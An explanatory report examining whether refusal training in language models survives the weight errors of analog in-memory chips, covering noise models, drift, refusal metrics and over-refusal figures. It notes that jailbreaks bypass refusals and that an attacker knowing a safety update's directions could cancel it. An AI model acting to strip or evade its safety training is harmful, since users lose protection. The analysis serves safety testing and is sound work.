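# Does Safety Training Survive on Noisy Analog AI Hardware?

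## The question and the terms it needs

An analog AI chip runs a neural network inside the memory that stores it. The chip stores each of the network's numbers as a physical quantity, usually the electrical conductance of a tiny memory cell, rather than as a string of bits, as a digital processor does. Engineers are pursuing this design because it could greatly reduce AI's energy use. However, it is less precise than digital storage because the conductances start out slightly wrong, fluctuate in use and drift over time.

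That loss of precision matters for safety testing. Suppose a developer tests a language model on a digital processor and finds that it refuses nearly every request for help with violence or fraud. A manufacturer then writes the model onto analog chips and sells them inside a household device. Each chip runs a slightly different copy of the model that nobody has tested. The copy may still write fluently and do arithmetic about as well as the original, but it may no longer refuse the same requests. It is an open question whether refusal degrades sooner than the model's other abilities.

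### Weights, activations and analog multiplication

A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next; even a fairly small model has a billion or more. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a particular prompt. Each layer multiplies a list of activations by a large table of weights (a matrix) and passes the result on. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

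On ordinary hardware, weights must move from memory to the processor before they can be multiplied. *Memory Is All You Need* (Wolters, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of alternatives to this design, reports that conventional machines use most of their energy to move data, orders of magnitude more than they use for arithmetic. Analog in-memory computing avoids much of this movement by doing the multiplication where the weights are stored.

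Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, describe how this works. The weights go into a grid of memory cells, each as a conductance proportional to the weight. A converter turns the incoming activations into voltages and applies them to the rows of the grid. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire. A second converter turns the total back into a digital number. In symbols, the current in column *j* is

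I_j = V_1·G_1j + V_2·G_2j + … + V_n·G_nj

where V stands for the voltages and G for the conductances. Take a column of two cells with conductances of 5 and 10 microsiemens, and apply 0.2 volts to the first row and 0.1 volts to the second. Each cell passes 1 microampere, so the column carries 2. If the second cell had settled at 10.5 microsiemens, the column would carry 2.05, which puts that sum off by 2.5%.

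At present, only part of a language model runs on analog hardware. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured language models on a cluster of sixteen analog chips. They placed the large weight matrices on the chips and ran all other computation on digital circuits. Büchel and colleagues assume a similar split.

A weight perturbation is any change to a trained model's weights that training did not make. Analog errors are one source. Sources on digital hardware include quantization, which rounds weights to a small set of values, and pruning, which sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network.

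### How a model learns to refuse

A language model gains most of its knowledge and skill in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which show the model how to behave as an assistant. Models usually learn to refuse requests during fine-tuning.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give a compact demonstration. They took three pretrained models and fine-tuned them on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, mixed with 1,000 harmful prompts that they had paired with refusals. For a prompt *x* and a wanted answer made up of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, this kind of training minimizes

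loss = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. Minimizing the loss makes the wanted answer more probable. Nothing in the formula marks a refusal as special; it is one more answer that the model learns to give to certain prompts. After this training, the two models with seven or eight billion weights refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, and a model with 1.5 billion refused about 75%.

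A full-scale training run follows the same order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an openly published model family. Pretraining the version with 32 billion weights took about 47 days, which covered a first stage of 5.5 trillion tokens and two shorter follow-on stages. The rest of the training took about nine days and consisted of fine-tuning on examples, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. Much of the data for those nine days was for mathematics, coding and following instructions, so refusal training accounted for only part of that time.

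Refusal is in this sense a late and small addition to an already capable model, but it is not necessarily fragile. Days and examples measure the effort that went into training, not how far the weights moved or how easily noise could undo the change. Safety training can also start earlier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that are exposed to the desired behavior from the start of pretraining.

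Besides teaching models to refuse harmful requests, developers use safety training to make them more honest and less biased, and to keep toxic language out of their answers. The 35 articles of the constitution behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* cover honesty, dignity and rights, and relationships and wellbeing, as well as harm. But most of the evidence on perturbed weights concerns refusal, probably because refusals are easier to count, and findings about refusal may not hold for honesty.

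### How researchers score refusal

The simplest test of safety training is to send a model plainly harmful requests and count how many it refuses. Researchers often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with. A harder test uses jailbreak prompts, which try to get past the refusal by disguising a harmful request, for example as part of a story or a role. A model can do well on direct requests and badly on jailbreaks, so a score means little unless the type of prompt is reported with it.

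Neither test can detect over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless prompt that resembles a dangerous one. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that refused every prompt would be "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". Their test suite contains 250 safe prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). They made another 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for instance by replacing the Python process with a person.

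Their first results show why both rates are necessary. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), fully or partly refused all 200 unsafe prompts, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A model from the company Mistral, given no safety instructions, refused almost none of the safe prompts but fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

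The two rates also tend to move together in training. Lu and colleagues found that as their models learned to refuse harmful prompts, refusals of alarming but harmless ones also rose, passing 20%. Their explanation is that training on one prompt changes a model's answers to others in proportion to how similar its internal responses to them are, and that its internal responses to a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike are very similar. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a model on harmful prompts alone reduced attack success on one jailbreak set to 2.1% or 3.1%, depending on how the researchers chose the training prompts. The same model then refused 74% to 84% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. Mixing such harmless prompts into the training reduced those refusals to between 30% and 51% but raised attack success to 5.1% or 7.9%.

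The scoring method can also change the measured rates, which matters when the effect of interest is a few percentage points. Röttger and colleagues labeled answers by hand, then rescored them by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by using the language model GPT-4 as a judge. For the Mistral model with safety instructions, hand labeling gave 87.5% full refusals on unsafe prompts, compared with 67% for the phrase search and 67.5% for GPT-4. The models ranked in the same order under all three methods, so a comparison within one study is safer than a comparison between studies.

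Büchel and colleagues, who ran XSTest on models with simulated analog noise, also used GPT-4 as judge. They count only full refusals in the refusal rate for harmful prompts, but count every answer short of full compliance in the rate for harmless ones. A partial refusal therefore counts against the model on both kinds of prompt. If the judge classifies unintelligible text as partial refusal, a heavily damaged model that produces only nonsense will appear to have stopped refusing harmful requests, even though it gives no harmful help.

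XSTest's prompts are short English questions without follow-up. Röttger and colleagues stress that the test can reveal a model's weaknesses but cannot establish its general safety. The test also has only 200 unsafe prompts, so a refusal rate near 80% has a standard error of almost three percentage points from the choice of prompts alone.

### Telling harmful from harmless, and the threshold for refusing

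Suppose a model refuses fewer harmful requests after its transfer to a chip. It may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Or it may tell them apart as well as ever and have become less inclined to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these possibilities. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

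d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 90% becomes about 1.28). The quantity d′ measures discrimination, and a larger value means that refusals separate the two kinds of request better. The quantity *c* is what Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, call the refusal threshold. A lower value means that the model refuses more readily. As they note, a test with harmful requests alone cannot tell a change in discrimination from a change in threshold.

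An invented example makes the difference visible. An original model and two perturbed copies of it give these results:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Copy A | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| Copy B | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0.00 |

A tester with only harmful prompts would see refusals fall by the same 20 points in both copies. Copy A still separates the two kinds of request as well as the original does, but its threshold has risen, while copy B has lost much of its discrimination. The difference between the two refusal rates, which Büchel and colleagues report alongside the rates themselves, would not cleanly distinguish these changes, because it drops from 80 points to 68 for copy A even though that copy's discrimination is intact.

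The distinction matters in practice because a threshold is easier to move than discrimination. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models under eight types of system prompt. Prompt type accounted for about 29% of the variation in threshold that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for discrimination. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. An operator might therefore be able to correct copy A with a stricter system prompt. The same change would probably do little for copy B except make it refuse more harmless requests.

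Changes in the weights can also shift a threshold on its own. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves. The training moved the models' threshold for acting without a significant change in how well they recognized when to act. A random change of the same size did not move the threshold. The paper studied AI agents deciding whether to take an action, so it applies to refusal only by analogy. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. Pushing a model's internal state toward refusal produced refusals without reversing its judgment of harm. An error in the weights could in principle damage one of these representations and not the other.

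### What "degrades faster" means

The claim that refusal degrades faster than capability sounds simple, but it depends on how one measures the loss. Imagine a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and solves 40% of a set of mathematics problems, and suppose that rising noise has this effect:

| Noise level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 80% | 70% | 40% | 15% |
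| Problems solved | 40% | 32% | 28% | 24% | 18% |

At noise level 2, refusal has lost 20 points and mathematics 12, so refusal has degraded faster in absolute points. But refusal has lost 22% of its starting score and mathematics 30%, so mathematics has degraded faster in relative terms. A third method is to compare the noise levels at which the scores collapse. If collapse means falling below half the starting score, refusal collapses at level 3 and mathematics at level 4. If it means a score below 30%, mathematics collapses at level 2 and refusal at level 4.

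Feng and colleagues use all three kinds of measure in their hardware study, though only for capability. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3 8B fell from 74.8% on digital hardware to 51.2% on the analog cluster, a drop of 23.6 points or 31.6% of its starting score. LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked text over many rounds instead of writing from left to right, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%, a drop of 7.4 points or 10.5%. By a provisional cutoff, LLaDA also tolerated about three times as much noise as Llama. LLaDA was therefore more robust by all three measures, but the measures could rank refusal and mathematics differently, because the two start from different levels and may decline along differently shaped curves.

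Feng and colleagues also separate the gap that exists between two models before noise from the loss that noise adds. The same distinction matters when comparing two behaviors of one model. If a noisy copy refuses 70% of harmful requests and solves 28% of problems, it has not necessarily kept its refusal better than its mathematics, because the model may already have scored higher on refusal before the noise.

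The choice of capability test also matters. A model that guesses on a four-option test still gets about a quarter of the answers right, whereas refusal rates and scores on problems that require a written answer can fall to zero. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make capability look sturdier than it is. Recent analog studies mostly test only capability. For example, *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) lists five benchmarks, which cover language prediction, reasoning and mathematics but not refusal.

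A fair comparison would test both behaviors on the same perturbed copies and measure each behavior's loss against its score on the unperturbed model. It would include harmless prompts, so that a shift in the refusal threshold is not mistaken for a loss of the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It would also use many copies, because every chip has its own pattern of errors. Büchel and colleagues repeated most of their noisy tests with ten random draws of the noise and found the repetition crucial. Even with many copies, an average can hide a single chip on which refusal has failed.

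There are three views about what such a comparison would show. The first is that refusal fails before capability, because developers add refusal late and with far less training than the model's other skills received. The second is that random noise leaves refusal mostly intact, because errors with no particular direction seldom disturb what refusal depends on. The third is that neither consistently fails first, and the effect depends on the specific error and model.

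## How an analog chip changes a model's weights

Each of these views depends on assumptions about the hardware's errors, including how large they are and whether two chips share them. The best-documented example of such hardware is IBM's HERMES Project Chip. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes its design and reports measurements of its errors. Each of the chip's 64 cores has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, so the chip holds about 4.2 million weights. It stores them in phase-change memory, which uses a material that conducts electricity well when crystalline and poorly when glassy. A pulse of current can turn part of the material glassy, and the size of that part sets the cell's conductance.

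### From a trained weight to a conductance

A cell can only take conductances between roughly zero and some maximum, so software first rescales the weights to fit. On the IBM chip the target for each weight is

G = W · G_max / W_max

where W_max is the largest weight on that core, ignoring sign, and G_max is the highest conductance that the cells can reliably reach. Suppose the largest weight is 0.4 and G_max reads as 160 units on the chip's output converter. A weight of 0.1 then has a target of 40 units. Conductances cannot be negative, so the chip gives each weight four memory devices, two for positive values and two for negative ones, and subtracts one side's current from the other's.

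Because W_max sets the scale for every weight on the core, one unusually large weight pushes the others toward the low end of the range, where errors are proportionally worst. Splitting a matrix over many analog grids, or tiles, limits this effect because each tile can have its own scale, so an outlier affects only the weights on its tile. Engineers split matrices because of their size. Büchel and colleagues note that a matrix in a language model can have 8,192 rows and columns, while an analog grid usually has between 256 and 1,024. Digital circuits then add up the partial results from the tiles.

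The chip then programs each device by sending a current pulse, reading the resulting conductance, and adjusting the next pulse based on how far the conductance is from the target. It stops when the conductance is within 5 units of the target or after 30 attempts. The remaining error is called programming noise. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit* (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2024), a guide to IBM's open-source simulator, attributes this noise to several causes, including mismatched voltages and variation between devices and between programming attempts. Using two devices per weight instead of one reduces the noise by a factor of about 1.4, according to Büchel and colleagues.

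### The size of programming noise

Büchel and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors measured on the chip's 64 cores, for the version with two devices per weight. They model each stored weight as the intended weight plus a random number from a bell curve centered on zero. The standard deviation of that random number is

σ = 0.0000123·w³ − 0.00306·w² + 0.245·w + 2.11

The formula makes sense only if *w* is the absolute value of the weight, and *w* and σ are percentages of the largest weight. For the largest weight, *w* = 100, it gives an error of 8.3%. If *w* ran from 0 to 1 instead, the typical error would be more than twice the largest weight, and no network could work. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) gives a second fit to the same chip, which supports this reading. That fit uses fractions instead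 of percentages. For a weight of zero, it gives an error of 0.014, or 1.4%, which is of the same order as the first formula's 2.11%.

| Weight (% of largest) | Typical error, σ (% of largest) | Error relative to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | – |
| 5 | 3.3 | 65% |
| 20 | 5.9 | 29% |
| 50 | 8.2 | 16% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 8% |

Larger weights have larger absolute errors but much smaller relative errors. For the smallest weights, the error can be larger than the weight itself. Taken literally, the formula gives a weight of 2 about a one-in-five chance of changing sign. IBM's simulator also offers a noise model that preserves signs, because positive and negative values are stored in separate devices.

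Dividing the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square weight gives a single figure for a whole matrix. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation one fifth of the largest weight, or 20 on the percentage scale, the average of σ² over all the weights is 27.3. Its square root is 5.2, so the error is about 26% of the root-mean-square weight. If a single outlier doubled the maximum, the standard deviation would be one tenth of the maximum, and the error would rise to about 39%.

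This estimate agrees with the average signal-to-noise ratio of 12.02 decibels that Büchel and colleagues report for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft language model with more than three billion weights. That ratio corresponds to an error of 10^(−12.02/20), or 25% of the signal. The match is only approximate, because an average of decibels over weights and layers is not the same as a ratio of overall sizes.

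Other noise models give smaller errors. In the same worked example, the second fit to the IBM chip gives about 17% instead of 26%. IBM's simulator includes a third model, based on measurements of many phase-change devices. For weights with nearly the same spread as in the example, the simulator guide reports a 13% error in the output of a multiplication one second after programming. The errors from these models differ by up to a factor of two, so a simulated result about refusal depends on which noise model the researchers choose. Büchel and colleagues used the noisiest of the three for their main results, in which Phi-3-mini's average score on nine capability benchmarks fell by about eight points.

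### How this compares with 4-bit rounding

Four-bit rounding is a useful comparison because developers often distribute language models in 4-bit formats. In a simple version, software divides the range between zero and the largest weight into seven equal steps, does the same on the negative side, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. Each step is therefore 14.3% of the largest weight. The root-mean-square rounding error is the step divided by √12, or 4.1% of the largest weight. In the worked example, that is 21% of the weights' overall size.

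Many 4-bit formats reduce this error by giving each small group of weights its own scale. In a group of 32 weights from a bell curve, the largest is typically about 2.3 standard deviations from zero, instead of the 5 in the example, so the steps are smaller and the error falls to roughly 10%. If the 26% estimate is right, programming noise is somewhat larger than the error of simple 4-bit rounding and more than twice the error of grouped rounding. If the 17% estimate is right, it falls between the two.

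Measurements on the chip suggest an error of similar size. Le Gallo and colleagues programmed a random matrix onto each core, multiplied it by 2,048 random inputs, and compared the results with exact arithmetic. They then worked out what weight precision would give a digital processor with 8-bit inputs and outputs the same total error. It was close to 3 bits with one device per weight, and between 3 and 4 bits with two. In the worked example, 3-bit rounding would give an error of 48% and 4-bit rounding 21%, so the estimate of 26% fits this measurement better than 17% does. The comparison is loose, because the measured error includes error from the converters and the test matrices may have had a different spread of weights.

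Rounding and analog noise can cause errors of the same overall size but affect individual weights differently. Rounding never moves a weight by more than half a step, which is about 7% of the largest weight in the example with a single scale. Analog noise has no such limit, and about one in twenty of the largest weights would be off by more than 16%. Rounding would also set about 28% of the example's weights, the smallest ones, to exactly zero, whereas an analog chip keeps their values and adds a random amount to each.

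### Reading and conversion

Further errors arise when the chip multiplies activations by the stored weights. IBM's simulator represents one output of this multiplication as

y_i = α_i · ADC[ Σ_j (w_ij + read noise) · (DAC(x_j) + input noise) + output noise ] + β_i

where *x_j* is an incoming activation, DAC is the conversion from digital to analog, and ADC is the conversion back. The stored weight *w_ij* already contains its programming error. The digital factors α_i and β_i convert the result to the units that the model expects. Calibrating them for each output can correct a steady error in a whole column, such as a converter that reads 3% too high. It cannot correct the separate random errors of the hundreds of weights in that column.

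Read noise is different each time the chip uses a weight. In the simulator's typical settings, it has a standard deviation of 1% of the largest weight. The circuits that collect the current add output noise of 4% of the product of the largest input and the largest weight. Memory devices also fluctuate over times much longer than a single multiplication. The simulator draws these slow fluctuations once for each moment at which it tests the model, but draws the fast noise again for every multiplication.

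On digital hardware, a model that always picks its most probable next token should give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. Read noise may make an analog copy's answers vary, even if it follows the same rule. If a request is close to the model's refusal threshold, the copy might refuse it on one attempt and comply on the next, so a user could keep trying.

The converters also round values. An 8-bit input converter has about 255 levels spread over a fixed range, and it clips any activation outside it. Widening the range clips fewer activations but leaves larger gaps between levels. Choosing a range is difficult for language models because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest. Büchel and colleagues had to begin training with ranges of 15 to 18 standard deviations because early clipping hindered learning. At 15 standard deviations, neighboring levels are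 12% of a standard deviation apart. The ranges tightened as training continued.

Digital systems can recalculate the range for every token, but doing this on an analog chip would take extra circuitry that cancels some of its efficiency, so analog designs usually fix the input ranges before use. Büchel and colleagues also assume the output converters have the same basic range in every layer. A prompt that produces unusually large activations could lose more to clipping than ordinary text does. It is not clear whether jailbreak prompts have this effect, but if they do, a test on ordinary requests would miss it.

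On the IBM chip, conversion reduced accuracy less than programming noise did. Le Gallo and colleagues tested an image classifier with 1.9 million weights. It scored 93.67% in software and 92.81% on the chip with two devices per weight. Most of the loss came from errors in the weights, while 8-bit rounding accounted for 0.2 to 0.3 points. A simulation with only these two errors came close to the chip's accuracy. This is good evidence for simulating analog hardware, but it concerns average accuracy in a network more than a thousand times smaller than Phi-3-mini.

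### Drift and its correction

Phase-change devices gradually lose conductance after programming. Both IBM papers describe this drift with the same law:

G(t) = G(t_0) · (t/t_0)^(−ν)

where G(t_0) is the conductance at a reference time *t_0* after programming and ν is the drift exponent. Under this law, a device loses the same fraction of its conductance each time its age grows tenfold. It loses as large a fraction between the first hour and the tenth as between the first year and the tenth.

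Suppose *t_0* is one minute and ν is 0.05. After a day (1,440 minutes), the conductance has fallen to 1,440^(−0.05), or 70% of its reference value. After a year it has fallen to 52%, so without a correction the chip would apply every weight at about half its intended size.

If all devices drifted equally, the correction would be simple. The chip would measure the average strength of its outputs for a set of test inputs just after programming and again later, then multiply all its outputs by the ratio of the first measurement to the second. In this example, that ratio is 1.93 after a year. In practice, ν varies from device to device. The next table shows the weights of devices with slightly different exponents after the chip applies the correction for ν = 0.05. A value of 1 means that a weight has its intended size.

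| Drift exponent ν | After a day, uncorrected | After a day, corrected | After a year, uncorrected | After a year, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

The correction restores the overall scale, but after a year it leaves one weight 30% too large and another 23% too small. A device whose exponent differs from the average by δ is off by a factor of (t/t_0)^(−δ), and this error keeps growing. Le Gallo and colleagues also found that the error in their chip's weights increased over time, even though they rescaled the output of each core. The correction multiplies output noise and converter rounding along with the signal, so these matter more as the chip ages.

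Some of the remaining error is systematic, because ν depends on the conductance as well as on the device. Large and small weights therefore fade at different rates, and the pattern should be similar on every chip of the same design. An argument that refusal survives because errors have no particular direction would apply to the random differences between devices, but not to this shared distortion.

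### Errors that stay fixed and errors that change

Analog chips have three further sources of error. The first is the resistance of the wires. IBM's simulator assumes only 0.35 ohms between neighboring cells, compared with 200,000 ohms for a fully conducting cell. But hundreds of cells share each wire, and the voltage drops as their currents add up, so the loss is greatest when many large activations are multiplied by many large weights. The second is temperature, which changes the conductances, so the same chip applies slightly different weights in a hot device than in a cool laboratory. The third is memory devices that stick at a high or low conductance, or cannot reach the values they need. More than 99% of cells could reach both ends of the required range on 63 of the IBM chip's 64 cores, and 98.4% could on the remaining core.

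| Source of error | When it changes | Does it differ between chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming noise | Only when someone reprograms the chip | Yes |
| Stuck devices | Rarely | Yes |
| Read noise | At every multiplication, with a slower part as well | Yes |
| Drift | Continuously, but ever more slowly | The average is similar; the variation around it differs |
| Temperature | With the surroundings | Partly |
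| Line resistance | With the input | Mostly no |
| Converter rounding and clipping | With the input | Mostly no |

Fixed errors are the easiest to test for. A chip with only programming noise would always run the same slightly altered model, so a safety test of that chip would stay valid. Drift limits how long the result remains valid. With read noise, the tester needs to run each prompt repeatedly to measure how often the chip refuses it.

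### Shared errors and individual errors

Quantization gives the same result each time. If a developer rounds a model to 4 bits and installs it on a million phones, every phone stores identical weights, so one round of safety tests covers the weights on all of them. If the rounding has weakened refusal, the developer can find the problem before release. A million analog chips would store a million different versions of the weights, and testing ten chips would provide only an estimate for the rest. If one chip in a thousand had stopped refusing harmful requests, a random sample of ten would miss the problem 99% of the time.

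An average score can also hide changes within a single chip. Le Gallo and colleagues ran an image-captioning network with 4.1 million weights on an analog chip. The chip and the software version scored almost the same over the whole test set, but they gave different captions for some images, and the chip's caption was sometimes better and sometimes worse. A language model on an analog chip could similarly keep its overall refusal rate while complying with some requests that the original model refused in testing.

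Some analog chips have both rounding error and programming noise. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that assigns each weight one of sixteen target conductances. Every copy of a model on such chips would have the same rounding error, and each chip would add its own programming noise.

### Analog hardware for language models in 2026

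Most analog chips are far too small for a modern language model. Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with several recent ones, which hold from about 64,000 to 76 million weights. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that programmable chips of this type hold fewer than 100 million. The networks in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison mostly recognize images, speech or body positions. Language models have also run on analog chips, but small ones. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration with ALBERT, a compact model for analyzing text.

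The IBM and Micron chip could ease the limit on size. Its makers bonded a logic chip to flash memory, which stacks cells in many layers, and reached a density of 4.8 million weights per square millimeter. The densest phase-change chip in their comparison holds about 66,000 per square millimeter. At the new density, a billion weights would occupy roughly 200 square millimeters instead of about 15,000. The prototype holds only 24 million weights and was used to run an image classifier with 11 million. The classifier scored 95.96% on a test with ten image categories, compared with 96.39% in software, and 76.57% on a harder test with a hundred categories, compared with 79.8% in software.

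The noise formula for IBM's phase-change chip does not describe flash memory. Flash cells store electric charge, so their errors may depend differently on the size of a weight, and they may not follow the drift law for phase-change memory. If flash proves to be the technology that can hold large language models, results from simulated phase-change noise may not apply to it.

Feng and colleagues tested two language models, each with about eight billion weights, on a cluster of sixteen physical analog chips. An even split would put about 500 million weights on each chip, far more than any chip in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison holds. The cluster therefore presumably uses much denser chips or loads the weights in portions. If it reloads them, drift has little time to build up, but each reload may introduce new programming errors.

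Other studies of models this large have used simulation. Büchel and colleagues added the noise measured on IBM's chip to Phi-3-mini and to a Llama model with about one billion weights. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* runs a similar test on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, which send each token through only a few of their many specialized parts. It proposes keeping the parts that process every token on digital hardware, because they are especially sensitive to noise and typically contain only 5% to 6% of the weights. In that design, the effect of noise on refusal would depend partly on whether the weights that matter for refusal are on the analog hardware.

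## The view that refusal fails before capability

Programming noise on IBM's phase-change chip amounts to roughly a quarter of the overall size of a weight matrix. Safety training usually changes the matrix by far less, so one might expect the noise to mask those changes while the skills from pretraining survive. Refusal also seems to depend on only the first few tokens of a reply and a single direction in the model's internal state. In several experiments, noise made models more harmful but left their reasoning or text prediction about as good as before.

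Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, states a version of this view as a hypothesis to test: any weight perturbation of a given size might disturb refusal because refusal is so concentrated. But the premises about size and concentration partly conflict, because noise easily masks a small change spread thinly over a matrix, while a concentrated change of the same size is much harder to mask.

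### How much training changes the weights

Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared eight openly released base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each weight matrix, Wang divided the Frobenius norm of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norm of the original matrix, then averaged these ratios over the model.

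| Model | Average change (% of the weights' size) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6 |

These figures cover everything the developers taught after pretraining, and refusal was only part of it. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) breaks the total down by stage for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier relative of the Olmo 3 models. Fine-tuning on examples changed the weights by 9.8% of their size. Preference training and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. No published figure isolates the part of the change that taught the model to refuse, but 1% is a reasonable value to try in a calculation.

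All eight changes in the table are smaller than the chip's error of 17% to 26%, and most are much smaller. But their size alone doesn't show that noise removes refusal, because post-training also taught these models to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. If noise erased every change of that size, they would lose those behaviors at about the same point as refusal, so refusal would not fail first.

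Ordinary 4-bit models are also evidence against the argument from size. Four-bit rounding changes the weights by roughly 10% to 21%, depending on the format, which is at least twice the change that post-training made to Llama-3.1-8B. Yet *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of the closely related Llama-3-8B still resisted 79% of harmful requests, compared with 89% for the original.

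### Whether noise covers a small change

This section estimates how much a safety update and random noise each contribute to the output of a single matrix. The estimate does not come from a published study.

In a hypothetical example, a weight matrix *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and every quantity is given as a share of its Frobenius norm. Safety training added an update *D* of size 1%, and the chip adds independent random errors of total size 26%. The input is a list of activations scaled to length 1. For a typical input, *W* produces an output of length 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

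Suppose that the update is as concentrated as it can be. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, and it has the form

D = 0.01 · u vᵀ

where *v* is the one input pattern that the update responds to and *u* is the one output direction that it affects, both of length 1. If the input matches *v* exactly, the update adds 1% along *u*.

The noise has the same total effect on every input. A matrix of this size has 4096² weights, so each error is typically 0.26/4096, or 0.006%. Because the input has length 1 and the errors are independent, the noise in any one output direction is also about 0.006%. There are 4096 output directions, so the total length of the noise is √4096 = 64 times larger, or 0.41%.

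If the update is instead spread out like a random matrix, it contributes about 0.01/64, or 0.016%, whatever the input.

| Contribution to the output | Share of W's norm |
|---|---|
| Rank-one update, matching input | 1% |
| Noise in all directions together | 0.41% |
| Noise along the rank-one update's output direction | 0.006% |
| Update spread out like a random matrix | 0.016% |

The concentrated update is about 160 times as strong as the noise in the relevant direction. The spread-out update is 1/26 as strong as the total noise. Its contribution is about 2.5 times as strong as the noise along its own direction, but that direction is different for every input, so there would be no fixed direction from which later layers could read it.

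Real updates fall between these extremes. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that the strongest direction of the average update held 4.2% of its squared size, compared with 0.6% for random noise. The rest was spread over many weaker directions. If a 1% update to the 4,096-wide matrix had this shape, its strongest direction would have a size of √0.042 × 1%, or about 0.2%. That is half the total noise but about 32 times the noise along that direction. The weaker directions would be much more vulnerable to noise.

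Other work suggests that safety updates can be concentrated. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) teaches safety with low-rank updates, in one comparison using only four directions per matrix. It also finds that these updates overlap slightly less with the weights used for reasoning than full fine-tuning updates do. But other kinds of training also produce concentrated updates. In Altaf's experiments, training on Wikipedia articles and on program code gave updates of broadly similar shape, and training on text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated updates. Other fine-tuned behaviors therefore probably share any protection that concentration provides.

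Concentration also creates a weakness, because an error equal to −D would remove the safety update completely despite being 26 times smaller than the chip's noise. Independent random errors are extremely unlikely to line up this way, but an attacker who knows *u* and *v* could produce such a change deliberately.

The estimate leaves out most of a real model. A language model has dozens of layers, and noise in one layer changes the input to the next, so that input may no longer match *v*. On the other hand, if 32 layers all push in the same direction, their contributions add up to 32 times one layer's, while independent errors add up to only about 5.7 times one layer's error. The nonlinear steps between the matrices can also turn a small difference into a large one or remove it.

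The errors on a chip are not fully independent either. Devices with similar conductances share part of their drift, and *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) reports that its devices' behavior over time depends on the conductance they store. An error that follows the pattern of the weights could have a larger component along the safety update than calculated.

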